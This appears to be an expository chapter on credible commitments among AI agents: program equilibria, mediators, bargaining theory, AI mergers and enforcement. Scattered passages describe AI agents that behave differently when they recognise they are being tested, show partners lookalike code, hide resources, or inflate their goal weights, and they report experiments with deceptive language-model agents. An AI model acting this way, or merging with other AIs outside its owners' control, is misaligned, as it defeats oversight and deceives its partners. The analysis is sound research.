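In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä proposes three tests for any method of making AI agents' commitments credible. The method should work for many kinds of agreement, not only where circumstances happen to help, as when someone lends a camera to a sibling they see every week. It should work for AI systems built in different ways, or at least for the kinds that developers are likely to build. The agents should also gain more from the agreements it makes possible than they give up to use it. Leskelä doubts that any known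 method clearly passes all three tests.

### Program games

In a program game, each party submits a program to act for it. Each program receives the others' source code as input and then chooses an action in the original game. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, so no party could gain by submitting a different program while the others kept theirs. Moshe Tennenholtz coined the term in 2004, although other researchers had described such games since the 1980s.

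In the first section's data dilemma, two companies' agents get 2 each if both send their data and 1 each if neither does. An agent that sends alone gets 0, and the other gets 3. In the program version, each company submits a program that reads the other company's program and then sends or withholds. The agents meet only once, and nobody can fine them afterwards. But if a company submits a different program, the other agent may act differently too, which gives the company a new reason to cooperate.

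Commitments that depend on other commitments can easily go wrong. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes two shops that both advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both promises, because each price would have to be $50 below the other. Similarly, if two programs each begin by running the other to determine what it will do, neither ever finishes.

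### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The simplest solution is a program that compares the other program's text with its own. It sends the data if the two are identical and withholds it otherwise. The program does not have to predict anything, so it cannot get stuck.

If both companies submit this program, the texts match, both agents send, and each company gets 2. If one company submits anything else, the texts differ, the other agent withholds, and the company that changed its program gets at most 1. Neither company gains by changing, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the agents meet only once.

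The equilibrium is fragile because the texts must match exactly. Caspar Oesterheld explained in episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026) that a single extra space is enough to break it. It also breaks if one company writes "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" and the other writes "if they are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect". The companies could agree on a text beforehand, but this is difficult if they write their programs at different times and for several purposes. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two AI-run charitable funds. The funds' programs may have to differ because each contains code for its own causes.

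A looser comparison is easier to fool. As Oesterheld remembered it, many programs in an early tournament searched their opponent's code for particular words, and the winning program contained those words but defected anyway.

### Cooperating on proof of cooperation

In 2014, Mihály Bárász and colleagues proposed programs that choose based on what the other program will do rather than how its code is written. Such a program searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

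When two copies of this program meet, each sends its data only after proving that the other will send, which seems to leave both waiting. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 resolves the puzzle. It says that if a formal system can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, then the system can prove the statement itself.

If the statement "both programs send" is provable, both programs will find the proof and send, which makes the statement true. The formal system can prove this implication from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore also prove that both programs send, so both find that proof and send.

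A search through all possible proofs might never end. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that the argument still works if each program considers only proofs up to a certain length, as long as the limit is high enough. The two programs do not need the same limit.

Extra spaces no longer matter, because they do not change what a program does. If the formal system proves only true statements, the program sends only to partners that will also send, so it cannot be exploited. A company that faces this program can get at most 2, and it gets 2 by submitting the same program.

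The outcome depends on which action the program tries to prove its partner will take. If a program sends unless it can prove that its partner will withhold, two copies of it will both withhold, even though this rule sounds more generous. This happens because Löb's theorem works just as well with "withhold" in place of "send".

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, solved the open problem of what happens when the cautious program meets the generous one. Swapping the labels "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions. The cautious program never cooperates with a partner that defects, so it must defect while the generous program cooperates. The cautious program gets 3 and the generous program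 gets 0.

Duclaux and colleagues also describe pairs of programs whose outcome nobody can yet determine. One program searches for a proof that its opponent is a particular program, and cooperates if the search fails. Before cooperating, a cautious partner would have to prove that this search fails. Whether such a proof can fit within the partner's length limit depends on an unsolved problem in logic, so the partner may be unable to confirm that the first program will cooperate even when it will.

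### Cooperating after a simulation

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that needs no proofs. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent's program would play against it and copies that action. Oesterheld compares it to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

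When two copies meet, the first usually runs the second, which usually runs the first again, and so on. Each run has a probability ε of ending the chain, so it eventually ends. The last program cooperates, and every earlier program copies that action, so both agents send their data.

An agent that always withholds gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε. This is less than the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation if ε is below one half. Partial cooperation does not pay either. If the opponent sends with probability *p*, Oesterheld's program sends with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p*. The opponent's average payoff is then

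1 − *p* + 2[ε + (1 − ε)*p*] = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*p*.

For ε below one half, this rises with *p* and reaches 2 when the opponent always sends. The calculation assumes that the opponent acts the same way in a simulation as in the real encounter. A program that could distinguish the two would send in the simulation, withhold in reality, and get 3.

A smaller ε makes the program safer but slower. Against an opponent that always withholds, it loses an average of ε compared with withholding too. With ε = 0.01, this loss is negligible, but two copies need a chain of about 100 runs on average. With ε = 0.25, they need only four, and an opponent that always withholds still gets only 1.5. Oesterheld suggested to Filan that software could also recognise the pattern and skip to the result.

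This method depends less on how agents are built, because an agent can run an opponent that it does not understand. It is also compatible with some proof-based programs, a question that *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) examines. For example, one proof-based program cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. It can easily prove this about the simulating program, which either cooperates regardless or copies its opponent's action. Both programs therefore cooperate.

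Simulation is harder in groups of three or more. If every program runs both of the others and ε is 0.01, each run starts 1.98 new ones on average, and the process may never end. A program could instead run one opponent chosen at random, but *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that it might punish the wrong agent. If agent 1 sees agent 2 defect, it cannot tell whether agent 2 defected first or was punishing agent 3.

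Cooper and colleagues solve this problem by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines the number of levels of simulation. Each program can then run all the others and still finish. They prove that without shared random numbers, simulation cannot sustain every outcome that programs can sustain by comparing their source code.

### Mediators

Agents that cannot read one another's code may still be able to rely on a mediator, a third party that publishes a plan for how it will act on behalf of any agents that let it choose their actions. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz developed the idea. Their mediator cannot force agents to use it, and it cannot fine or pay them.

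In the data dilemma, the mediator could announce that it will send both agents' data if both use the mediator, and withhold an agent's data if only that agent does.

| | Agent 2 sends | Agent 2 withholds | Agent 2 uses the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 sends** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent 1 withholds** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Agent 1 uses the mediator** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Using the mediator is never worse for an agent than withholding, and it is better if the other agent uses the mediator too. Both agents therefore have good reason to use it. Mutual withholding is still an equilibrium, though, because if agent 2 withholds, agent 1 gets 1 whether it withholds or uses the mediator.

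The mediator does the same job as the exact-copy program, but it works for agents of any design. It needs less power than the enforcer of the contract in the first section, because it never has to collect a penalty. But the agents must trust it to follow its plan, and it must control the actions they hand over. A later section covers experiments with AI agents and mediators.

### Which outcomes conditional commitments can sustain

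Kalai and colleagues treat programs, contracts and hired representatives as commitment devices, which choose a player's action depending on the other player's device. In one of their examples, each spouse in a divorce can hire a flexible or a tough lawyer. A flexible lawyer cooperates only with another flexible lawyer, so hiring one has the same effect as submitting a program that cooperates only with its copy. Each device responds to the other device rather than to the action that device chooses, which avoids the shops' problem.

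Their main result is a folk theorem, meaning a result that shows a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. It covers any two-player game with finitely many actions, provided that the players know the game and each device can observe the other. Players may decline to commit and choose an action privately. Kalai and colleagues construct a single set of devices whose equilibria include every pair of average payoffs that meets two conditions. The players must be able to reach the pair together, if necessary by randomising jointly, and each player must get at least the lowest payoff the other could force on it.

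Each device in the construction specifies a joint plan, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the two plans match, the devices add their random numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to select a pair of actions from the plan. As long as one player picks its number at random, the other cannot influence the result. If the plans differ, both devices use their fallback actions, which the players have chosen to hold down each other's payoffs, so neither player can gain by specifying a different plan.

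Players can do better by randomising jointly. In a game that Kalai and colleagues analyse, two players each decide whether to fight for a prize. A player that fights alone gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both fight, they get 2 each, and if neither does, they get nothing. Fighting is the dominant strategy. With the devices, the players can toss a fair coin to decide who fights and average 5 each. Tennenholtz had proved a similar theorem for programs that randomise separately, but in this game separate randomisation gives the players at most 3.125 each on average if both are to get the same amount.

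The theorem also holds for larger groups if the agents that punish a deviation can coordinate their actions. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the approach to agents that have private information and can disclose it conditionally.

Conditional commitments do very well on Leskelä's first test because they can support almost any agreement, but they support bad agreements just as well. In the data dilemma, each agent can guarantee itself 1 by withholding, so any reachable pair of payoffs that gives both at least 1 can result from an equilibrium. Oesterheld described to Filan an equilibrium in which one agent always cooperates and the other does so 60% of the time. With this dilemma's payoffs, the first agent would get 1.2 and the second 2.4. The first agent accepts this because the second agent's program will always withhold if the first submits any other program.

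Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. If one company submits a program that always withholds, the other can do no better than to withhold too. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that every equilibrium of the original game in which nobody randomises remains an equilibrium when the players submit programs, no matter how much information the programs can access.

### Enforcement without a choice of agreement

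These models are non-cooperative because each party chooses its own program, and submitting it is a move in the game. Yet they produce agreements that the parties cannot gain by breaking, which cooperative game theorists assume. They do not explain which agreement the parties will reach.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts. Either may sign any contract, but the sale goes ahead only if both sign the same one. If a sale would benefit both, many contracts would be acceptable to both, so they would be unlikely to pick the same one without talking. Non-binding talk would probably be enough, since each prefers a shared contract to none, but they would still have to agree on the price.

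Cooperative theory addresses this remaining question. The Nash bargaining solution would give the two agents a payoff of 2 each in the data dilemma, because their positions are identical. Their developers could write this solution into the programs. But if the developers chose different solutions, both agents could still end up with their fallback payoffs, even with commitment technology that worked perfectly.

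Programs can enforce threats as well as promises. In the earlier example of a service provider, agent 1, and its customer, agent 2, agent 1 can raise its payoff from 1 to 2 at agent 2's expense by using a program that shuts the service down unless agent 2 pays the high fee.

The threat works only if agent 2's developer takes it into account. If agent 2's program always pays the low fee without reading anything, agent 1's best option is to keep the service running. Leskelä makes a similar point about commitments that are hard to verify. Two agents that both want a deal will share the work of checking each other, but the target of a threat has no reason to help prove that the threat is real. Simple automatic devices are an exception because they are easy to verify and well suited to destructive threats.

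### When groups can change their programs together

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can benefit by changing its program alone. Agents that can negotiate might change their programs together, so a stricter standard is a strong equilibrium, in which no group can do this in a way that benefits all its members. Many games have no strong equilibrium, and Monderer and Tennenholtz studied mediators partly because mediators create strong equilibria in games that otherwise lack them.

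In the data dilemma, the stricter test rules out mutual withholding because both agents would gain by switching to the exact-copy program together, even though neither can gain by changing its program alone. Only efficient outcomes that give each agent at least 1 remain. The core imposes the same requirement on two agents, so the non-cooperative model gives much the same answer as the cooperative one once pairs can change their programs together. The non-cooperative model still does not single out one division.

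With three agents, there may be no outcome that every coalition would accept. An earlier section showed that the core is empty when any two of them can decide how to spend a shared budget. Programs that vote for an equal split as long as the others do are an equilibrium, because one vote cannot change the result. But two agents can submit new programs that vote to give each of them half the budget, and some pair can overturn any other division in the same way. No program or mediator can prevent this without power over agents that refuse to take part.

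In the market with three sellers, programs have the opposite effect. Suppose each seller's program floods the market and drives the price to zero unless the other two programs follow the agreed plan. A pair that abandons the plan then earns nothing, so no group can gain by leaving the full cartel. Sellers might not carry out such a ruinous threat themselves, as discussed in an earlier section, but a program that nobody can change will do so automatically. The same threat can sustain a plan in which X makes all 36 of the profit and Y and Z make none, because Y and Z would also earn nothing if they abandoned it. Checking that no group can gain by deviating therefore does not guarantee a reasonable division of the profit.

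Under a milder version of the test, a group's plan to depart does not count if some of its members would then gain by abandoning the plan in a way that is itself stable. Like Ray and Vohra's theory of binding agreements, this version counts only credible departures.

### Whether the code on display is the code that runs

All the program equilibria above assume that each agent sees the program that will really determine what its partner does. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the only possible outcomes are the equilibria of the original game if each agent can replace its program with one that looks the same to its opponent but takes any action the agent likes. This result does not cover equilibria in which agents choose their programs at random. In the data dilemma, an agent would substitute a lookalike that withholds, its partner would still send, and the first agent would get 3 instead of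 2. Because both agents can do this, they cannot sustain cooperation.

Agents may be able to cooperate without full transparency. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma and varied how much of its uncertainty about an opponent's identity each program could remove. Some programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% confident that the opponent was a kind they would cooperate with. When signals based on behaviour removed 47% of the uncertainty, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome. At 48%, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty before cooperating needed complete transparency.

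The exact thresholds depend on those eight programs, which the researchers fixed in advance. An agent that could write a convincing lookalike would bring back the problem unless other agents could read its full code.

Trained neural networks are a harder case than these short programs. A network's behavior depends on a vast number of values set during training, and even experts can learn little from those values about what it will do in a given negotiation. Cooper and colleagues accept that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about a large network's output. Leskelä expects that AI systems could be as opaque to one another as people are, or more so, because systems that different developers train separately lack the shared evolutionary history that helps people read each other. This opacity counts against code-reading on the test of architecture. Leskelä also suggests that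 capable systems might later redesign themselves to be easier to read if that made enough profitable deals possible.

An agent could instead test its partner on sample cases without reading its code. Duclaux and colleagues note that this deters cheating only if the partner cannot tell the tests from the real encounter. The simulating program has the same weakness, and AI models that recognise when someone is evaluating them could exploit it.

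Agents can cheat even when their code is perfectly readable. Leskelä warns that an agent might secretly change something in its environment before it lets others inspect it. For example, agent 1 could replace the contents of a file with worthless data, then reveal a program that does send whatever the file contains. An agent could also publish one program and run another, or keep a way to override the published one.

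An opaque agent could reduce these problems by writing a short, readable program for a single deal. Its partner would then need to understand just that program, not the whole agent, but would have to know that the program alone controls what the deal covers. The two agents could place their programs and data with a host that neither controls, but they would then be relying on a third party again. Leskelä doubts that simple automatic devices could represent most of the complex agreements agents would want.

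### Language models that read and write the programs

Until recently, researchers studied program games mainly with short, human-written programs. Language models can now write such programs and judge what other programs will do. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' code, so agents would not need identical texts or formal proofs.

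In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well language models understand such code. They gave the models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all of ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly about 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% of the time when they replaced every name with a meaningless string. The models did worse on programs that made random choices.

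Suppose an agent sends its data only to partners it judges to be cooperative, and judges each partner correctly with probability *a*. A partner that always sends gets 2*a* on average and one that always withholds gets 3 − 2*a*, so sending is better if *a* is above three quarters. At 88% accuracy, they would get 1.76 and 1.24. Newer models should read code more accurately than o4-mini, but partners with something to gain would also write code that is harder to judge than these programs, which were not written to deceive a language model.

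Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had Kimi K2 agents write programs to play against each other. They told some agents simply to maximise their payoffs, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive when it helped. Each pair played ten matches. Between matches, an agent could study its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own. The programs could also read each other during play.

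Agents of every type did best against the cooperative ones. The deceptive agents took some advantage of them but did not substantially outscore their opponents overall. The researchers then used the payoffs to simulate populations in which more successful types became more common. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable. In a game where players collect coins on a grid, the agents that simply maximised their payoffs took over.

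These results are only weak evidence that code can make agreements bind. The programs read their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards, when the agents relied more on what had happened before. Each match of the Prisoner's Dilemma lasted ten rounds, so a program could reward or punish its opponent's earlier moves without reading any code. In that game, the agents increasingly settled on simple variants of tit for tat. A clearer test would use a single encounter, where only the code could support cooperation.

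Language models have made more progress with proofs. Over about two months, Duclaux and colleagues formalised their theory in roughly 159,000 lines of code for the proof checker Lean, most of them written by agents based on Anthropic's Claude models. Lean confirms every theorem, so nobody has to trust the models that wrote the proofs. An AI agent could likewise prove to a partner what a short program will do, since checking a proof takes far less work than finding one. The project's proofs cover programs of a few lines, which Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge are still far from neural networks.

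## Merging into one agent with a shared goal

An agent that shows its code to a partner could still run different code later. Two AI agents could avoid this problem by replacing themselves with a single agent, so that neither remains to break the agreement. The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed in 2008 that two AIs could jointly build a third, give it a goal that combines theirs, and hand over to it everything they control.

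### Building a successor together

Dai later adapted a procedure that Tim Freeman had suggested for proving what code an AI runs. In Freeman's version, agents 1 and 2 watch the construction of a new machine with a known program. Agent 1 then gives its resources to the machine and shuts down, so agent 2 knows which program it is dealing with. In Dai's version, agent 2 also gives its resources to the machine and shuts down.

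The agents first bargain over the successor's program. They then build the successor together, and each checks that it runs the agreed program. Finally, they transfer their money, computing power and other resources to it.

One agent might cheat by keeping its resources after the other has handed over its own. Dai proposes writing a fallback into the program. In the data dilemma, the successor would send both agents' data if both had handed over control. If only agent 1 had, the successor would withhold agent 1's data, as agent 1 would have done itself. Agent 1 therefore loses nothing by going first. The payoffs are the same as with the mediator in the previous section, but the agents build this mediator themselves and don't have to trust an outsider.

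Dai conjectured that merging allows exactly the same agreements as reading each other's code. Agents that can read each other's code could all adopt one decision program, and several machines running one program are much like a single agent in several places. Later discussion supported the conjecture for two agents that can randomise jointly, so merging can sustain the same range of outcomes as the programs in the previous section.

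That range is wide, and merging does not narrow it. Dai presented merging as a substitute for courts, not for bargaining. When a critic objected that an agreement can't be assumed without explaining how the agents reached it, Dai replied that this was a separate problem. Dai had first expected merging AIs to combine their beliefs and goals by a formula, but later decided that cooperative game theory fit better, because an AI will merge only if the terms make it worthwhile. If agents can merge, the coalition value v(S) is the total payoff that the members of S could secure by becoming one agent.

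### Combining two goals

*Value handshakes*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes deals in which AIs with different goals trade by adopting a mixture of those goals. It includes a passage by the writer Scott Alexander, who imagines an AI from Earth that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and one from the Andromeda galaxy that wants to turn it into thumbtacks. If they fight, either could be wiped out. Both would spend resources on weapons, and the winner might be too weak to resist a third party.

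A theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955 describes what the mixture must look like. It concerns agents that choose between gambles by expected utility, meaning the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an essay on combining many people's preferences in one AI, gives a version with three conditions:

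- Every party, and the successor, ranks gambles by expected utility.
- If every party prefers one gamble to another, so does the successor.
- There is at least one pair of gambles that all the parties rank the same way, with none of them indifferent.

For two parties with utility functions U₁ and U₂, the successor must then maximise the expected value of

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂,

where the weights w₁ and w₂ are fixed, neither is negative, and at least one is positive. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, notes that Amartya Sen and others objected to Harsanyi's use of the theorem as an argument for utilitarianism. Merging agents can ignore that dispute, since they want a deal that wastes nothing and need not think it morally right.

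In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) show geometrically where the weights come from. Each plan the successor could follow gives the parties a pair of expected utilities, which we can plot as a point. Because the successor can randomise between plans, the points fill a region with no dents in its edge. Through any efficient point, we can draw a straight line that has the whole region on one side. The line's slope is the rate at which one party's utility trades for the other's, which fixes the ratio of the weights.

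In the earlier example with 12 hours of computing time, agent 1's payoff was its hours and agent 2's was the square root of its hours. The Nash bargaining solution gave them 8 and 4 hours. At that division, one unit of agent 2's payoff traded for 4 of agent 1's, so a successor with weights of 0.2 for agent 1 and 0.8 for agent 2 would choose the same division. The agents can therefore bargain over the result first and work out the weights afterwards.

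If the agents skip bargaining and add their utility functions on a common scale, one of them may do better by not merging. Suppose we scale each agent's payoff to run from 0 for no hours to 1 for all 12, and the sum is highest when agent 1 gets 9 hours and agent 2 gets 3. If agent 2 could rent 3.5 hours by itself, it would refuse to merge on those terms. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) argues against such scaling for this reason and would take the weights on the utility functions from a bargaining solution.

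Treutlein also shows that agents that stay separate must all maximise the same weighted sum of their payoffs to reach an efficient outcome. Suppose one agent values a unit of agent 2's payoff as much as 4 units of agent 1's, while the other values them equally. The first might give up 3 units of agent 1's payoff to gain 1 for agent 2, while the other gives up 1 unit of agent 2's payoff to gain 2 for agent 1. Together, these choices leave agent 1 one unit worse off and agent 2 no better off.

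### When fixed weights cannot share

Suppose two agents must divide a dollar and each agent's utility equals the amount it gets. If agent 1 has weight w and receives x dollars, the successor maximises

wx + (1 − w)(1 − x).

The successor gives the whole dollar to agent 1 when w is above one half and to agent 2 when w is below it. At exactly one half, every division gives the same weighted sum, so the weights alone give the successor no reason to choose an even split over any other. Harsanyi's theorem still holds, because an even split does maximise the sum when the weights are equal.

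The agents can fix this by bargaining over a lottery that determines the weights. They might toss a fair coin and give all the weight to the winner, so that each expects half a dollar. To give agent 1 an expected 70 cents, they would use a lottery that it wins 70% of the time. After the draw, the successor is an ordinary agent with fixed weights. Both agents have to hand over their resources before the draw, or the loser would keep its own.

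Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, gives a starker example of the difficulty. One AI gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the reachable universe becomes paperclips, and another gets 1 if at least 60% becomes staples. Otherwise each gets 0. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or convert half the universe each. A successor that maximises the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal was more likely to be achieved, however small the difference. The AI with the other goal would foresee this and refuse to merge. Choosing the goal by coin toss would instead give each AI close to a 50% chance of success.

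Readers of *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* discussed a similar pair of AIs, each with a 30% chance of getting its way if they fight. Both would accept any lottery that gives each of them at least that chance. But a successor that ranks gambles by expected utility would never prefer such a lottery to both of its possible prizes, whatever its utility function. One participant accepted that tossing a coin to choose the successor's goal before building it works technically, but found this unsatisfying because the original AIs have to pick the odds and the successor does not embody what they jointly wanted. This matters little if the aim is to carry out one deal, but the losing AI's goal has no influence on anything the successor does later, including any further merger.

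### Parties with different beliefs

Harsanyi's fixed weights also depend on the parties agreeing about probabilities. In an example from Dai's 2008 message, two AIs find a locked safe. Each values the contents at 3 and a dollar at 2, and trying a combination costs a dollar. Each is 90% sure of a different combination. Separately, each would try its combination and expect 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a probability of 0.45, expect only 1.35 from trying it, and leave the safe alone. The AIs would therefore rather not merge.

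Andrew Critch worked out what an efficient successor should do instead in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), and developed the result with Stuart Russell later that year. The successor judges each party's interests by that party's own beliefs. After it has made observations o, it maximises

w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂ | o].

Here P₁(o) is the probability agent 1 originally gave to the successor's observations o, and E₁[U₁ | o] is agent 1's expected utility under its own beliefs, updated on o. The terms for agent 2 are defined the same way. An agent that predicted the observations better therefore gains influence.

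Suppose two agents start with equal weights of 0.5, and agent 1 thinks the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.8 while agent 2 thinks it is 0.2. If it rains, agent 1's weight is multiplied by 0.8 and agent 2's by 0.2, giving 0.4 and 0.1, which are then rescaled to 0.8 and 0.2 so that they add up to 1. If it stays dry, the new weights are 0.2 and 0.8. After a second rainy day with the same forecasts, agent 1's weight would be about 0.94. The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule for updating beliefs, but here it changes how much each agent's goal counts.

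The shift works like a bet that both parties want because each expects to win. In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 0 from no cake, 20 from half and 30 from all of it. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure the cake is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green. An even split gives each 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

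No fixed weights produce this policy, because Alice gets the whole cake only if her weight is at least two thirds, and Bob gets it only if hers is at most one third. With equal starting weights and Critch's rule, Alice's weight becomes 0.9 if the cake is red and 0.1 if it is green, so the robot gives her the whole cake if it is red and gives it to Bob if it is green. If they had been only 60% sure, her weight would have moved to 0.6 or 0.4, and the robot would have split the cake whatever its colour.

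When the parties have the same beliefs, the probabilities are always equal and the weights don't change, so Harsanyi's formula is a special case. Critch and Russell assume that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. This is a strong assumption, since learning that a capable partner disagrees is often a reason to change one's mind.

### When a party would rather undo the merger

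After a rainy day, agent 2 has a weight of only 0.2 in a machine that it half paid for. A party can end up with little from a merger even when the parties' beliefs are the same. Suppose a paperclip maker and a staple maker have 50 units of steel each. They will soon learn which product yields two items per unit and which yields one, and both possibilities are equally likely. Working separately, each would make 75 items on average. A successor that gives their goals equal weight would put all 100 units into the better product and make 200 items, so each AI expects 100 of its own product on average. But the AI whose product yields less gets none, when it could have made 50 with its own steel.

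If the parties had only signed a treaty, the loser would want to leave once the bet was settled. Critch and Russell say that contracts with built-in bets could make negotiations more successful, provided the parties remain willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. A full merger doesn't need this condition because the loser has shut down and its resources belong to the successor. The condition still matters when the parties continue to exist after the deal. For example, two companies that build a shared AI could withdraw their data or shut off its power after a bad result.

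In reply to Critch's result, Dai argues that AIs that expected to merge would use decision procedures that survive merging, much as an AI able to rewrite itself would settle on a procedure it had no wish to replace. Dai tentatively suggests updateless decision theory, in which an agent picks the plan that looks best according to its original beliefs and follows it whatever it later observes. Such an agent would not want to reopen the deal because it had lost a bet. It would see the weights as fixed, because Critch's successor always follows the plan that maximised the weighted sum at the start. The weights seem to move only if we recalculate the sum after each observation.

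Dai had not worked this out in detail. Neither Dai's suggestion nor Critch's theorem covers uncertainty about the consequences of what an agent already knows, such as the value of a distant digit of π. The reply also applies only to agents built in this way. An agent that judges every deal by its latest beliefs would still want to back out, and only having handed over its resources would stop it.

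### Whether AI agents have goals they can merge

The formulas above take the parties' utility functions as given, but critics doubt that advanced AIs will have explicit ones. Even if an AI behaves as though it were maximising something, its goal may be spread through a neural network in a form that nobody can write down.

Dai answers that the AIs could merge without writing their goals down. They would only have to find the parts of their networks that evaluate outcomes and build a successor that maximises a weighted average of their outputs. Dai concedes that they would probably have to look inside these parts to set the weights. An evaluator's output has no natural scale, so an AI that multiplied its scores by ten before the merger would gain ten times the influence if nobody noticed.

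If some AIs' goals are too entangled with the rest of the network to extract, Dai expects those AIs to be outcompeted by AIs with separable goals, which can merge and coordinate better. This reply is weaker because it assumes that separable AIs would be nearly as capable in other respects, and that merging is enough of an advantage to decide the competition. One critic compared the argument to the naive idea that evolution must favour cooperative animals, when it often favours those that take the benefits of cooperation without cooperating themselves. Dai replied that a merger is mutual by construction, which deals with free riding between the parties. But outsiders can still benefit, as the lone seller did when its two rivals formed a pact.

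### Checking the successor and collecting the resources

*How could AIs see each other's source code* describes how an inspector might verify a running AI by attaching a debugger to the processor, copying the memory, reconstructing the program from the copy, and proving that it has the desired properties. It calls this a hard and unsolved problem. Joint construction avoids part of the work because the parties watch the machine being made and don't have to reconstruct an unknown program. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, published on If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book on AI risk, likewise suggests that AIs unable to inspect each other's minds could oversee the construction of a third AI together.

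But parties who watch a machine being built learn only which program it contains, and it is hard to tell what that program will do if the successor is a large neural network. The danger is greatest when one party is much more capable and could propose a design with a flaw that the other cannot find. Dai's description of the procedure does not answer this objection, because it assumes that each party can check the design.

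Dai's fallback clause deals with an agent that openly refuses to hand over its resources, but not with one that hides some of them. For example, an AI could keep a copy of itself on a rented server and use it against the successor later. Some resources are also hard to transfer, such as a licence in the agent's name or a favour that a third party owes it. Others may belong to the agent's owner, so the agent has no right to give them away.

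Merging is also harder when an AI has an owner. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai points out that an AI that people can shut down or alter seemingly could not merge with one that people cannot control in the same way. The second AI would be giving its resources to a successor that somebody else could redirect. Many commercial agents would be under this kind of control, so they would need their owners' consent to merge.

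### Hanson's doubts about shared values

Robin Hanson argues for preserving human institutions by comparing the arrival of very capable robots to choosing a country in which to retire. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly want a country that respects their property. If robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law that protects people, people could live comfortably on their savings. Dai replied in a 2019 post that AIs would not need this law if they could settle their own disputes, which Dai expected them to do by something like merging.

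Hanson found it implausible that AIs would coordinate vastly better than people. He argued that many things besides values affect coordination, and that agents with identical values can still coordinate badly. Dai asked what those other things were and argued that most coordination costs come from conflicting values. Large companies, for example, lose a great deal to shirking, to the monitoring meant to prevent it, and to managers who build empires. A company whose staff all wanted the same thing would have none of these problems.

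*Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems* gives Hanson's side some support. A doily-maker knows that some people would like to buy doilies but not who they are, and sharing their values would not help the maker find them. A merged AI would have less trouble with this than two separate ones, because it would combine what both knew. The trouble would return if it ran thousands of copies in different places, each with its own task and local knowledge. So Dai's reply is convincing about the problems caused by mistrust between the parties, but it does not address the difficulty of organising a large system.

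Dai also argued that designers can explore a far wider range of minds than evolution could, and that some of those minds must be much better at coordinating than people are. This argument doesn't depend on utility functions or merging. It makes better coordination likely at some point, but critics who expect coordination to improve gradually can accept that. They also note that current AIs cannot merge at all.

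Mergers would make law unnecessary only if all the powerful AIs joined, and coalition theory gives reasons to doubt that they would. Treutlein shows that a smaller group can do better on its own than under the Nash bargaining solution for a larger group. In the earlier example of three agents with 100 to share, the Nash solution gives each a third, but A and B could get more by merging without C. They might later offer C a place on worse terms. Until C accepted, the merged agent and C would still have different goals and would need law or some other outside enforcement to hold them to any deal.

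## Enforcement by courts, escrow and arbitrators

Agents that stay separate and cannot rely on reading each other's code need somebody else to hold them to a deal. Cooperative game theorists assume that this enforcer exists and always succeeds. In practice, an enforcer has four jobs:

- Identification: it must know which agent made the promise, or which person or company is behind that agent.
- Observation: it must find out what each party did.
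- Interpretation: it must decide whether those acts satisfy the terms.
- Sanction: it must be able to impose a loss larger than the gain from breaking the agreement.

### How large the loss must be

Suppose that an agent gains g by breaking an agreement, and that the enforcer then imposes a loss of L with probability p. This probability is low if breaches go unnoticed, if they are hard to prove, or if the enforcer often fails to collect. An agent that cares only about its average payoff keeps the agreement if

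pL > g.

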